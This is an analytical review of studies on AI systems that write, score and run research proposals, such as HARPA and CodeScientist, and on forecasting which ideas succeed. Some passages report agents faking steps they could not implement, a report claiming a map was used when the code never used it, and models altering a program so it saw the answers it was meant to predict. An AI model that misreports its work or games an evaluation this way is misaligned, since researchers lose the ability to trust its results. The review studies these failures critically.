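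One HARPA proposal combines two known techniques for reducing noise when a program learns to find the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. The plan is to start with five random graphs of 10 to 15 points, then use 20 larger graphs, and stop there so a person can check the results before the full experiment.

### Twelve experts, one rater per proposal

The team recruited 12 experts through the freelance site Upwork and paid them $35 an hour. Half were PhD students, and most of the others were faculty members or postdocs. Each expert chose one or two papers in their own field, published before 2025 and cited at least 20 times. HARPA and AI-Researcher each wrote two proposals for every chosen paper, or 40 per system across the 20 papers. The topics ranged from fake news detection to medical applications.

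The expert who had chosen a paper rated all four of its proposals, in random order and without knowing which system had written each one. A strict rater therefore lowered both systems' scores equally. Only one expert rated each proposal, so the study provides no measure of how much experts agree.

Seven of the review form's 11 items come from Si and colleagues' form, and Vasu and colleagues added the other four. One of the seven is feasibility, which still means how feasible the proposal is for a computer science PhD student with one to two months.

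| New item | Lowest score (1) | Highest score (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Mostly speculative or invented | References or accepted knowledge support every major concept and step |
| Motivation | The idea seems arbitrary | The literature makes a compelling case for the problem |
| Coherence | The parts do not fit together | Problem, methods, tasks and metrics fit together seamlessly |
| Specificity | Too vague to understand or replicate | Precise enough to replicate easily |

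None of the 11 items measures testability alone. The specificity item comes closest, since it also covers how clearly the proposal states a testable goal or hypothesis.

The table gives the mean scores for the nine items about proposal quality. The other two items record the expert's familiarity with the topic and confidence in the review.

| Quality | AI-Researcher | HARPA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
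| Grounding | 5.98 | 6.83 | +0.85 |
| Feasibility | 5.50 | 6.28 | +0.78 |
| Motivation | 6.13 | 6.45 | +0.33 |
| Specificity | 7.00 | 7.28 | +0.28 |
| Overall | 6.20 | 6.43 | +0.23 |
| Coherence | 7.20 | 7.08 | −0.13 |
| Expected effectiveness | 6.78 | 6.65 | −0.13 |
| Excitement | 6.45 | 6.25 | −0.20 |
| Novelty | 6.43 | 5.98 | −0.45 |

Only the gains in grounding and feasibility are statistically significant, and Vasu and colleagues do not mention correcting for the number of qualities they tested. The simplest correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. The feasibility gain (p = 0.017) would not meet that threshold, and the grounding gain would meet it on one of the team's two tests (p = 0.002) but not the other (p = 0.017).

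Individual ratings also overlapped heavily, with feasibility scores ranging from 1 to 10 for HARPA and from 3 to 9 for AI-Researcher. Given the averages and spreads, a random HARPA proposal would be rated more feasible than a random AI-Researcher proposal about 61% of the time.

Part of the grounding gain may come from how the team set up the comparison. HARPA received the expert's chosen paper, whereas AI-Researcher received only a topic extracted from the abstract. The team used the papers AI-Researcher had retrieved while working as its reference lists. One expert gave an AI-Researcher proposal 2 for grounding, mainly because several listed papers had nothing to do with the method. The proposal might have scored higher with a list chosen to fit its finished version.

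The same expert wrote that the proposed method "looks feasible" but rated its feasibility only 4, because the description was two or three lines long and left out the mathematics. Some of the feasibility gap may therefore reflect how detailed the proposals were.

### How CodeScientist runs a proposal

*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent that ran the proposals. Four of the seven HARPA researchers also worked on CodeScientist. The agent writes Python code for an experiment, runs it in an isolated environment, reads the output and error messages, and revises the code. It repeats this until it judges the experiment complete or reaches a limit. In its original tests, each run was limited to 25 rounds of debugging, $10 and six hours. The average run took 131 minutes and cost $4.23.

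After a run, a language model reads the plan, code, results and log. It labels the run as faithful, as having deviations or as having errors, and decides whether the results support the hypothesis, reject it or are inconclusive. Vasu and colleagues count faithful runs as successes, runs with errors as failures, and most others, such as those with deviations, as uncertain.

A run can therefore count as a success even when the hypothesis is rejected. For one such run, HARPA had proposed that a search system would be faster and more accurate if it adjusted how many features it used according to each query's complexity. CodeScientist tested this on 200 queries. The adjustable system took 4.01 milliseconds per query, compared with 2.41 for the ordinary one, and the two had identical scores on all three accuracy measures. The model labelled the run faithful and the hypothesis rejected.

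The identical scores may be a real negative result, but different search methods seldom score exactly the same on every measure, so someone should check whether the adjustment ever changed the search results. The agent also calculated one of the method's inputs for only the first 100 of 730 documents to save money.

Even a run that follows the plan exactly may not test what the reader expects. A HARPA proposal on detecting toxic text in several languages calls for human annotators, but CodeScientist cannot recruit any. The plan therefore has the code simulate them, using "annotator personas" with different levels of expertise, so a run could count as a success without any person having judged a text.

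### Counting proposals and counting runs

Vasu and colleagues ran each of the 80 proposals five times. They report the outcomes as a count of proposals and as an average success rate. The last row of the table is calculated from that average.

| | HARPA | AI-Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Successful proposals | 20 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Uncertain proposals | 4 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Failed proposals | 16 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
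| Mean share of faithful runs per proposal | 0.24 | 0.065 |
| Faithful runs | about 48 of 200 | 13 of 200 |

HARPA's success rate is 50% if we count proposals but 24% if we count runs. Vasu and colleagues do not explain how they combined five runs into one outcome for these proposals. For a later experiment, they kept the run that best represented the proposal. If they did the same here, one faithful run out of five was probably enough for a proposal to count as a success.

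On that reading, HARPA's 20 successful proposals averaged 2.4 faithful runs each, and AI-Researcher's 11 averaged 1.2. At least nine of those 11 must have worked only once in five attempts. HARPA's success rate is nearly four times AI-Researcher's with one attempt per proposal (24% against 6.5%), but less than twice AI-Researcher's with five (50% against 28%).

The evidence for a difference is also stronger when comparing runs than when comparing proposals. Vasu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference in mean success rates. For the proposal counts, 20 successes against 11, standard tests give a p-value between about 0.04 and 0.07. The difference in failures could easily be due to chance.

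### Do the ratings track execution?

HARPA had higher feasibility ratings than the other system and more successful runs. With only two systems, this is weak evidence that the ratings predict anything, because a rating unrelated to execution would still favour the more successful system half the time. HARPA also scored higher on grounding, motivation, specificity and overall quality, so the same reasoning would show that any of these predicts success. It would also show that novelty and excitement, on which HARPA scored lower, predict failure.

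A better test would correlate feasibility ratings with how faithful the runs were, separately for HARPA's 40 proposals and AI-Researcher's 40. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports these correlations, although the team has a rating and five runs for every proposal.

The result might still be inconclusive. With 40 proposals, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant. If these feasibility ratings are as unreliable as the single ratings in Si and colleagues' study, their expected correlation with any outcome would be at most about 0.35. Having several raters score each proposal would help more than extra runs.

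The feasibility ratings also concern a PhD student with two months, who can download a dataset, ask a colleague for help and leave a model training for a week, whereas CodeScientist has a few hours. An expert could correctly give a proposal 8 for feasibility on this form even if CodeScientist failed on it every time.

#### Help that only HARPA received

HARPA's prompts to GPT-4o describe the agent that will run the proposal as one that runs Python experiments and cannot use human ratings, private or external datasets, or any training or fine-tuning of models. GPT-4o gets this description when it drafts the hypothesis, when it writes and answers the questions, and when it chooses the final version. CodeScientist's planner then divides the experiment into a very small pilot, a larger pilot and a full version.

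AI-Researcher kept its original settings, except in the step that supplied its topics. Si and colleagues had designed it to propose prompting research for people to carry out. One of its proposals here, which HARPA's instructions would have ruled out, is a new method for training neural networks. It calls for training a translation model, agents that play Atari games, and an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures. The proposal's estimate for the image classifier alone is 85 to 90 hours.

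The proposal also has a section of example prompts, left over from the template for research on prompting. The "prompt" in this section is an instruction to train the image classifier, followed by the accuracy the agent predicts. Vasu and colleagues converted HARPA's proposals into small pilots, but they do not mention doing the same for AI-Researcher's.

The comparison shows that the whole HARPA system, including its instructions about the agent, writes proposals that suit CodeScientist better than AI-Researcher's do. This is useful to anyone running such an agent, but it does not show how much the literature search contributed. To find out, the team could give AI-Researcher the same agent description and planner, or remove both from HARPA. HARPA had nearly four times as many faithful runs as AI-Researcher, but experts thinking of a PhD student rated its feasibility less than a point higher,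 which suggests that the description and planner matter a great deal.

### What CodeScientist's own reviewers found

Vasu and colleagues used a language model to decide which runs were faithful and reported no human check. Jansen and colleagues had people check CodeScientist's results, and many failed.

CodeScientist generated about 2,000 ideas on language-model agents and virtual environments such as text games. An expert picked 50 that looked practical and wrote brief comments on most of them. CodeScientist then ran each of these 50 ideas five times. It completed 41% of the 250 runs. Another 32% ran out of debugging rounds, 18% ran out of time, and 9% needed more code than the model could write at once.

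| Stage | Results remaining |
|---|---|
| Ideas run | 50 |
| Flagged by CodeScientist as interesting | 19 |
| Judged sound and at least slightly new by most of three outside reviewers | 13 |
| Accepted after one of the authors read the code and repeated the experiment | 6 |

The outside reviewers read only the papers CodeScientist wrote. Of the seven results that passed their review but failed the final review, three disappeared when the author repeated the experiment with more data. In another, CodeScientist reported that an agent did better when it built and verified a map of facts about its surroundings, but in the code, the agent never used the map and chose its actions at random. Two of the three outside reviewers had judged that experiment sound.

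Such errors are hard to find. The average program was about 500 lines long, and Jansen and colleagues note that a single line can make an experiment unfaithful even when the rest of the code matches the report. The debugging instructions warn the model against faking steps it can't implement, a mistake it often makes. A model that reads the code afterwards may catch some of these fakes, but nobody has measured how many it misses.

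Some of HARPA's 20 successes are therefore probably not faithful. HARPA would keep its lead if mislabelling is equally common for both systems. But its plans are smaller and come in CodeScientist's own format, which might make them easier for a model to check, or make the model more likely to accept them. A human review of the code for the 31 successful proposals would resolve most of this uncertainty.

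Even a run that follows the proposal faithfully may produce nothing of value. All six surviving results were incremental, such as the finding that a language model's confidence in its predictions about a text game was a poor indicator of their accuracy. They also depended on human help. When CodeScientist generated and ran 100 ideas on its own, only two results passed the author's review.

### A scorer trained on earlier runs

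Vasu and colleagues also trained a language model to predict which proposals CodeScientist can run. They took 275 highly cited papers from computational linguistics, had HARPA write up to five proposals for each, and ran each of the 1,222 proposals five times. At CodeScientist's original average cost per run, the 6,110 runs would total about $26,000.

Of these proposals, 29% succeeded, 52% failed and 19% were uncertain. In the expert study, 50% of HARPA's proposals succeeded, compared with 28% of AI-Researcher's. The success rate here is close to AI-Researcher's, even though the generator and agent were the same as in HARPA's half of that study. The experts' topics may have been easier for CodeScientist, or the team may have combined the five runs differently. Either way, the 50% is not a reliable estimate of HARPA's general success rate.

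In the first stage of training, Claude Sonnet 4 compared pairs of proposals on the same topic while reading the logs of their runs. It scored both proposals on six criteria, chose the one more likely to run, and explained its choice without mentioning the logs. It chose correctly 87% of the time, and the team kept only the explanations that led to correct choices. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to write similar explanations from the proposals alone. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the smaller model for choosing the proposal that had succeeded.

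On 186 pairs of proposals, each with one success and one failure, the trained scorer picked the success 81% of the time. The same model without the training was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. All these proposals came from HARPA, so the scorer could not do well just by recognising which system had written them. The experts' ratings were not tested in this way.

#### Possible overlap between training and test

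The 81% may be too high because the scorer had probably seen the test proposals during training. The second stage used 226,170 additional pairs, which is exactly 359 × 630, the number of successes times the number of failures implied by the percentages above. The team therefore seems to have paired every success in the dataset with every failure, including those in the test. The scorer could have learned which particular proposals succeeded rather than what makes proposals succeed.

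The first stage has a similar problem. The paper describes splitting "proposals" into training, validation and test sets, but the sets add up to 3,459, the number of pairs, so the same proposal could appear in both a training pair and a test pair. A cleaner test would set aside all the proposals from some of the 275 papers before training.

#### What the scorer could save

Suppose a laboratory takes HARPA proposals two at a time and runs only the one the scorer prefers, and the scorer's 81% accuracy holds for new proposals. Among proposals with a clear outcome, 36% succeed, so both proposals in a pair would succeed 13% of the time and exactly one would succeed 46% of the time. The scorer would pick the successful one in 81% of those mixed pairs, so about 51% of the laboratory's runs would succeed, compared with 36% without the scorer.

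The laboratory would not necessarily get more interesting results. The next table shows how often the scorer and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on which of two proposals was better on each criterion.

| Criterion | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Successful execution | 80% |
| Faithfulness | 79% |
| Cost efficiency | 73% |
| Valid, conclusive result | 69% |
| Complexity | 67% |
| Interestingness | 55% |

The scorer's agreement on interestingness is close to what guessing would give if there were no ties. It was measured against another model's judgments, and no person judged whether the results were interesting. A laboratory that relied on the scorer alone might run mostly safe, dull experiments. It could instead use the scorer to remove proposals unlikely to run and have an expert choose from the rest.

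Vasu and colleagues expect the scorer to adapt to other agents because its prompt describes what the agent can and cannot do, but they tested it only with CodeScientist. An agent that can train models or work for several days would succeed on many proposals that CodeScientist could not finish, so the scorer would probably need new training data. The team also did not run the scorer on the 80 expert-rated proposals, which would have shown whether it predicts success better than the experts do.

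### Later versions and related tests

HARPA has since appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference. The ACL Anthology's page for its first author, Rosni Vasu, lists the paper under 2026. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

The closest follow-up uses proposals from HypER, the earlier system that supplied HARPA's first step. *AstaBench* (2025) includes 50 difficult research tasks that began as HypER proposals. Software ranked the proposals, and human experts then discarded or fixed the infeasible ones. Newer agents, including the one in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), have since attempted these tasks.

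The scoring is stricter than CodeScientist's, which gives a whole run a single label. Each task has a list of requirements, and an agent gets credit for a requirement only if its report, code and other files all support it. But the experts removed or repaired the infeasible proposals before any agent tried them, so the benchmark cannot show whether those proposals would have failed.

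## Forecasting which idea will work

HARPA's scorer predicts whether an agent can run a proposal, but not whether the proposed method will beat a rival. Several teams have tested forecasts of which method will win. A person or a model reads a research goal and two ideas, without seeing any results, and predicts which idea will score higher on stated benchmarks.

Suppose the student with the medical-exam proposal can test only one method, the objection step or the vote over five answers. The goal is accuracy on three public exams. If voting is more accurate on two of the three, "voting" is the right forecast, whether the margin is ten points or half a point.

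A forecast of which idea will work can be checked, unlike a rating for excitement. In Si and colleagues' execution study, expert scores for untested ideas had little or no relation to the scores given after the ideas were run. Models trained on past results do better, at least on published methods, and the newest models also do better than chance without special training.

### Pairs of ideas from conference papers

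Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took their ideas from papers at ten conferences on language, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each paper, listed the methods the paper compared and copied their results from the tables. It then described each method without mentioning results. Papers often describe rival methods briefly or unfavourably, so the model took those descriptions from the papers cited for them.

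The team paired methods only if the same paper had tested both, because different papers may use different data or settings. The winner was the method that did better on most benchmarks. The team dropped ties and pairs tested on fewer than three benchmarks.

Sixteen computer science and electronic engineering students then checked the test pairs against the papers. The most common mistake was getting a metric backwards, such as treating higher error as better. The students also checked samples of one another's work, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the fourth.

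The forecasting model was GPT-4.1, whose training data ended on June 1, 2024. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published after that date, so GPT-4.1's training data could not have included the result. The 6,000 training pairs are older.

### How the system makes a forecast

The system first searches for papers that might help. The two ideas have usually not been compared, so it looks for work on similar methods or on parts of the new method. It retrieves 15 papers per search, all from before June 2024, summarises them and discards the irrelevant ones. It repeats these steps until it judges that it has enough.

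On 600 test pairs, summaries of full papers raised untrained GPT-4.1's accuracy from 42.0% without a search to 53.0%, while summaries of abstracts lowered it to 38.8%. Abstracts alone pushed the model towards older ideas.

GPT-4.1 then reads the goal, the two ideas and the summaries, and predicts which idea will work better. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it for this step by continuing its training on the 6,000 older pairs and their correct answers, which raised accuracy on the full test set from about 52% to 77%. Training the model to write out its reasoning first gave only 48%, perhaps because it learned from its own explanations, which were often poor.

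#### What counts as chance

Wen and colleagues are probably too harsh in describing the untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, as no better than random guessing. As in *Tampered ML*, an answer counted as correct only if it was right with the ideas in both orders. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

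A model that scores 52% could therefore still have some skill. For example, a model that gives the same answer in both orders on 70 of 100 pairs, and is right on 52 of those 70, scores 52% but is right 74% of the time when it is consistent. A model that is always consistent but knows nothing would score about 50%, so readers can't tell the two apart from the score alone. The trained system's 77% is well above chance either way.

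### Experts on 45 pairs

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, such as reasoning and agents. About two-thirds had published on their topic. Each researcher judged 6 to 12 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each.

| Forecaster | Correct, of 45 pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
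| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

With 45 pairs, the margin of error on each accuracy is about 14 points. The system got seven more pairs right than the experts' majority vote, a gap of 16 points. If their errors were unrelated, the margin of error on that gap is about 20 points, so the result suggests that the system is better than experts but doesn't establish it.

The pairs may also have been harder than usual. The paper's introduction calls them "challenging", although its description of the method says only that the team sampled them from popular topics. The system's accuracy was 64.4% on these pairs and 77% on the full test set, so the fair comparison is between 48.9% and 64.4%.

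The 60% for the best experts is not evidence of skill, because the team picked them by their scores on these same pairs. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The experts also agreed with one another little more than random guessers would. They matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five random guessers would match it 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

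Scientists in other fields also struggle to predict results. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested experts and models on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts answered about 20% correctly and the models between 14% and 26%. Many questions required a number or a written answer, so these figures can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two ideas.

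The experts knew which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they judged the outcome to be, though even the strongest models in that study, such as GPT-5.2, are about a year old. The experts' results suggest that it is useful to ask an expert how predictable a result is before relying on their forecast.

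### Ideas that nobody had published

Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 35 ideas from Si and colleagues' execution study, about half of them written by an AI. None of the ideas or results had appeared online. The team compared each idea with its baseline and excluded ties, which left 33 pairs. The system correctly predicted which of the two would do better in 21 pairs, or 63.6%.

The margin of error is about 16 points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from just below 50% to about 80%, a range that includes both chance and the 77% from published papers. How much skill the result shows also depends on how many ideas beat their baselines. If 21 of the 33 had lost, always predicting that the baseline would win would have been just as accurate.

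The system also had an advantage that a real forecaster would lack, because its descriptions of the ideas came from papers that participants wrote after revising the ideas and running the experiments. A stricter test would give the system the original proposals and compare its forecasts with the first reviewers' scores for those proposals.

### Smaller models trained on leaderboards

Mule and colleagues showed in May 2026 that a much smaller model can learn the same task. They used Papers with Code, a site that ranked published methods by their benchmark scores. From 724 of its NLP leaderboards they built 11,488 pairs, each with a winner on one benchmark. They kept 869 pairs for testing and checked those by hand.

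The table shows accuracy on the test pairs and on a second set of 705 pairs from fields outside NLP, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. As in the 2025 study, an answer counted as correct only if it was right in both orders of the pair.

| Model | NLP pairs | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5, untrained, high reasoning | 61.1% | 46.0% |
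| Qwen3-8B, trained to name the winner | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, best version trained to reason first | 72.7% | 46.0% |

Training gave the small model a 16-point lead over GPT-5 in NLP but no lead in other fields. Another version did slightly better in those fields, at 49.1%. The small model may have learned more about which kinds of NLP method tend to win than about how to judge new ideas in general. Learning which kinds win was easier because the team did not split the NLP pairs into training and test sets by date. No test idea appeared in the training pairs, but other methods from the same years did, so the model could have learned that one generation of methods usually beats an earlier one.

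Some trained versions favoured newer ideas, especially when the gap in scores was large. One began to output "more recent" as a reason for its choices, even when the descriptions contained no dates. Favouring newer ideas is reasonable for old leaderboards, but it can't help a laboratory choose between two ideas written this week.

The pairs also mix results from different papers, which Wen and colleagues avoided. A method can top a leaderboard because it used a larger model or more data, and a forecaster will then learn to favour larger models and more data instead of the better idea.

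Still, part of the skill carries over to independently built pairs. The best of the small models scored 67.5% on a version of Wen and colleagues' test set. That is above the 51.4% that Mule and colleagues cite for untrained GPT-4.1 with a literature search, but below the 77% that the trained GPT-4.1 had reached.

### Choosing which experiments to run

A forecast is useful only if it leads to better choices. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasts do so, using an agent that tries to improve machine-learning programs. At each step, the agent writes modified versions of its best program so far. Running them all would take too long, so a second model, the research preference model, picks one to run.

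The labels for the accuracy test came from the agent's earlier runs. The team extracted 1,000 pairs of programs that had started from the same parent. The better program in each pair was the one that led to the higher test score, either itself or through later changes to it. This method favors ideas that are worth building on, but Foster and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased toward programs that scored well early, because the agent spent more time on them and they had more chances to produce a high score later.

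The preference models were not trained for this task. In one version, a model only reads the plans, the code and the scores of earlier attempts. In the other, it can also run small pilot experiments, for example on part of the data.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, reading only | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading only | 67.4% |
| Three models, with Opus 4.8 making the final choice | 69.4% |
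| GPT-5 with a 5-minute limit on pilots | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 with a 30-minute limit | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 with a 4-hour limit | 84.0% |

Five minutes of experiments raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points, and almost four more hours added less than six. So a laboratory that can run even a crude test of two ideas would do better to run it than rely on a forecast based on the text alone.

#### Whether the choices improved the results

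In the main test, the agent worked on 20 other tasks, with 24 hours on one graphics processor and ten attempts for each. At each step it wrote 15 candidates, and the preference model compared them in a knockout tournament. Qwen3.6-27B both wrote and judged the candidates, so the gains can't come from a stronger judge.

On a scale where 1 is the best published result, the agent averaged 0.684 when it chose at random, 0.711 when it used a preference model that only read, and 0.729 when the model also ran pilots of up to five minutes. Running all 15 candidates at each step and keeping the best would have given 0.748, not counting the extra time. Reading alone achieved about 40% of that possible gain over random choice, and reading with pilots achieved about 70%. Both versions with the preference model matched the random agent's final score after about 15 hours instead of 24.

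The improvement is small enough that much of it could be due to chance. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either preference model beat a run without one about 59% of the time, and the 95% confidence intervals start at 50.7% and 50.2%. But runs in which the model chose better candidates tended to end with higher scores (a correlation of 0.55), as one would expect if better choices raised the scores.

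An earlier study also found that imperfect forecasts can speed up an agent. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested models on 18,438 pairs of programs written by agents. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. An agent that used such forecasts to discard candidates reached good solutions six times faster and scored 6% higher. Unlike the models in SciPredict, these models were more accurate when they were more confident, so the agent could ignore their least confident forecasts.

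### Newer models without special training

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked five newer models to predict how much an idea would change a program's score (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, October 2026). AI models had proposed and implemented 288 ideas for changing programs across eight machine-learning tasks. The five forecasting models read the task, the current code and score, the idea and the changed code. The table covers the 269 ideas with usable results.

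| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 69% |

The middle column shows how closely the forecasts followed the actual changes, with 100% meaning a perfect linear relation. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would on average achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea. All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations.

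These ideas were probably easier to tell apart than real proposals. For half the cases, the team had asked for changes that would worsen the score, to get results in both directions. Researchers usually choose between ideas that are all meant to help. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks: Opus 5.5's forecasts explained 94% of the variation on one and 39% on another.

The forecasters did not favour their own ideas, and it made little difference which model carried out an idea. When two models each carried out the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result. The exceptions included vague ideas that left important choices to the model carrying them out. A forecast for a vague proposal is less useful because it depends on choices nobody has made yet.

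#### Records of earlier experiments

Models forecast much better when they can read the results of similar experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which had used about 172,000 GPU hours. Claude Opus 5 ranked untested changes by how much it expected them to help. Without records of earlier experiments, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual rankings across five kinds of experiment. With records from the same kind of experiment, the correlation was 0.77.

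More reasoning helped far less than adding records. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to the maximum increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89. The weakest of 13 models with records beat the strongest one without them.

Opus 5 also made better choices with records from the same kind of experiment. When it had to choose three of 16 candidates, it lost 58% less gain on average by missing the best one. Records from other settings helped too, but they can be misleading. A variant of a training method called Muon worsened a model called Nanochat, which already used Muon. A simple statistical forecast had predicted an improvement because Muon variants had mostly improved models in other settings. Opus 5 had predicted the actual result almost exactly without any records.

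Forecasts are far from perfect even when a model can see its earlier results. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given the earlier experiments in the same run. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the unavoidable error from random variation.

### What published winners leave out

Researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the methods they compare it with, and they often put more work into tuning their own. Forecasters trained on papers could therefore learn to recognise which method the researchers proposed. Always choosing that method might score well above 50% on pairs like those of Wen and colleagues, but it would not help a laboratory choose between two of its own ideas.

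Wen and colleagues looked for such shortcuts. Their system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did, and adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas did not make it more likely to pick them. They also had a model propose 289 other features that might sway the system, such as complex mathematics. Accuracy averaged 81% when the winner had the feature and 69% when it did not, so these features influenced the system but can't explain most of its accuracy. These checks don't correct for the selection in the papers themselves.

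The forecasts also provide little information about feasibility. These tests include only ideas that already have results, so the published pairs contain no projects that ran out of money or needed data nobody could get. A forecaster might also correctly predict that a method requiring a thousand GPUs will outperform one that a student could test on a single machine.

Poor grounding can make a forecast more favourable. If a proposal copies a successful method under a new name, the method will probably work again, and a literature search may find evidence that it works. The forecast would be right, although the proposal adds nothing new.

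A laboratory that ran only the predicted winners would also never learn which rejected ideas would have worked. It could run a few rejected proposals, chosen at random, and compare their results with the forecasts. This would use some of its experiments, but it would measure the forecaster's accuracy on the laboratory's own ideas and produce the kind of records that improved Opus 5's forecasts.

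## Agents that run every proposal

Most forecasting tests use ideas that someone has already chosen to test. In two studies from 2026, automated agents attempted every proposal, including the unpromising ones. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the same ideas could run or fail depending on which model wrote the code. In *rTaste*, models forecast and ranked their own experiments before an agent ran them, but the rankings did little to identify the best one.

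Neither study had people rate the proposals or the results. Two other studies from the same year included human judgment. In one, researchers graded agents' papers on their own research questions, and in the other, experts competed with models at designing experiments.

### From an idea to a score

Si and colleagues chose two problems with a clear measure of success. The mathematics task is to improve the final stage of a small language model's training so that the model solves more problems from a public dataset. The existing method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the better answers. It reaches 48.0% accuracy. The text task is to train another small model from scratch within 25 minutes to predict web text as well as possible. The existing method reaches a loss, or prediction error, of 3.255, where lower is better.

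An idea for either task starts as a short text with notes on the code changes it needs. The executor passes this text and the existing program to a language model, which writes ten versions of the changes. If a version can't be applied to the program, the executor sends the error back to the model, which can correct the version up to two times. The executor keeps the first version that can be applied, waits for available GPUs, runs the program and records the score. If the program crashes, the idea gets no score.

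Si and colleagues describe no step that checks whether the code correctly implements the idea. Their completion rate is the share of ideas that produce a valid score, which is the least demanding outcome. A score can also be misleading. Early in development, models several times changed the program in a way that let the trained model see the words it was supposed to predict, and the team had to redesign the evaluation to prevent this.

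### The same ideas with a different executor

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrote 50 ideas for each task. The table shows how many of the ideas produced a score when Sonnet wrote the code and when GPT-5 wrote it.

| Task | Sonnet runs its own ideas | GPT-5 runs the same ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84% | 42% |
| Text | 90% | 78% |

On the mathematics task, changing the executor halved the number of completed ideas from 42 to 21, a difference too large to be due to chance. The gap on the text task was only six ideas, which could be chance.

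Both executors, Sonnet and GPT-5, had the same ideas, hardware and time limit, so a single feasibility score for each idea could not have been right for both. A rater who expected about 84% of the mathematics ideas to run would have been accurate about Sonnet but badly wrong about GPT-5.

GPT-5 may have been worse at this kind of coding, since it also completed fewer of its own ideas than the Claude models did of theirs. Or a model may leave out details that it would fill in correctly itself but that another model has to guess. Having Sonnet run GPT-5's ideas would help distinguish these explanations.

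Most failures involved complicated changes or software that the executor could not install. For example, Claude 4.5 Opus proposed two similar ways to limit how much each training step changes the model. The first used tighter limits for words near the start of an answer and reached 59.8% accuracy. The second also varied the limits between groups of answers, and its code failed. A programmer could probably have fixed the code, so the failure is stronger evidence of the executor's limits than of a flaw in the idea.

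A low score can be equally hard to interpret. Sonnet suggested rewarding the model for giving varied answers to the same problem, which resembles a method from a recent paper. One version scored 19.2%, compared with 48.0% for the existing method. A single run can't show whether the idea doesn't suit this task, the bonus for variety was too large, or the code had a mistake.

### When the score becomes a target

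Si and colleagues then used the scores to train an idea-writing model, Qwen3-30B. In each round, the model wrote 256 ideas for the mathematics task or 128 for the text task, and the executor tried to run them all. Ideas that failed to run received a reward of zero. Training made the model more likely to write ideas like those that had scored well.

On the mathematics task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round did not improve. Much of the rise may have come from fewer ideas failing to complete. If every completed idea had matched the existing method's 48%, a rise in the completion rate from 53% to 71% would have produced the same increase.

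The ideas also became simpler and more alike. On the text task, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round proposed one of two easy changes: swapping one standard way of rescaling numbers inside the network for another, or averaging the model's weights over the course of training. After 68 rounds, 119 of 128 did. The model also reasoned less before writing each idea. In the early rounds, the ideas with the longest reasoning failed most often, probably because they were more complicated.

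Ideas with a higher average reward can be less likely to produce a high best result, as an invented example shows. Suppose a cautious idea runs 95% of the time and reaches 49% accuracy. An ambitious idea runs half the time, and is then equally likely to reach 62% or 30%. If failed runs score zero, the average reward is 0.47 for the cautious idea and 0.23 for the ambitious one, so training favours the cautious idea. But a laboratory that tries eight such ambitious ideas has a 90% chance that at least one reaches 62%, while eight cautious ideas never exceed 49%.

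A feasibility score would probably be an even worse training target. The reward in this experiment at least included accuracy, whereas a score for running successfully would be highest for a proposal to repeat the existing method unchanged. The same problem could arise if someone trained a model to write ideas that get high scores from HARPA's scorer.

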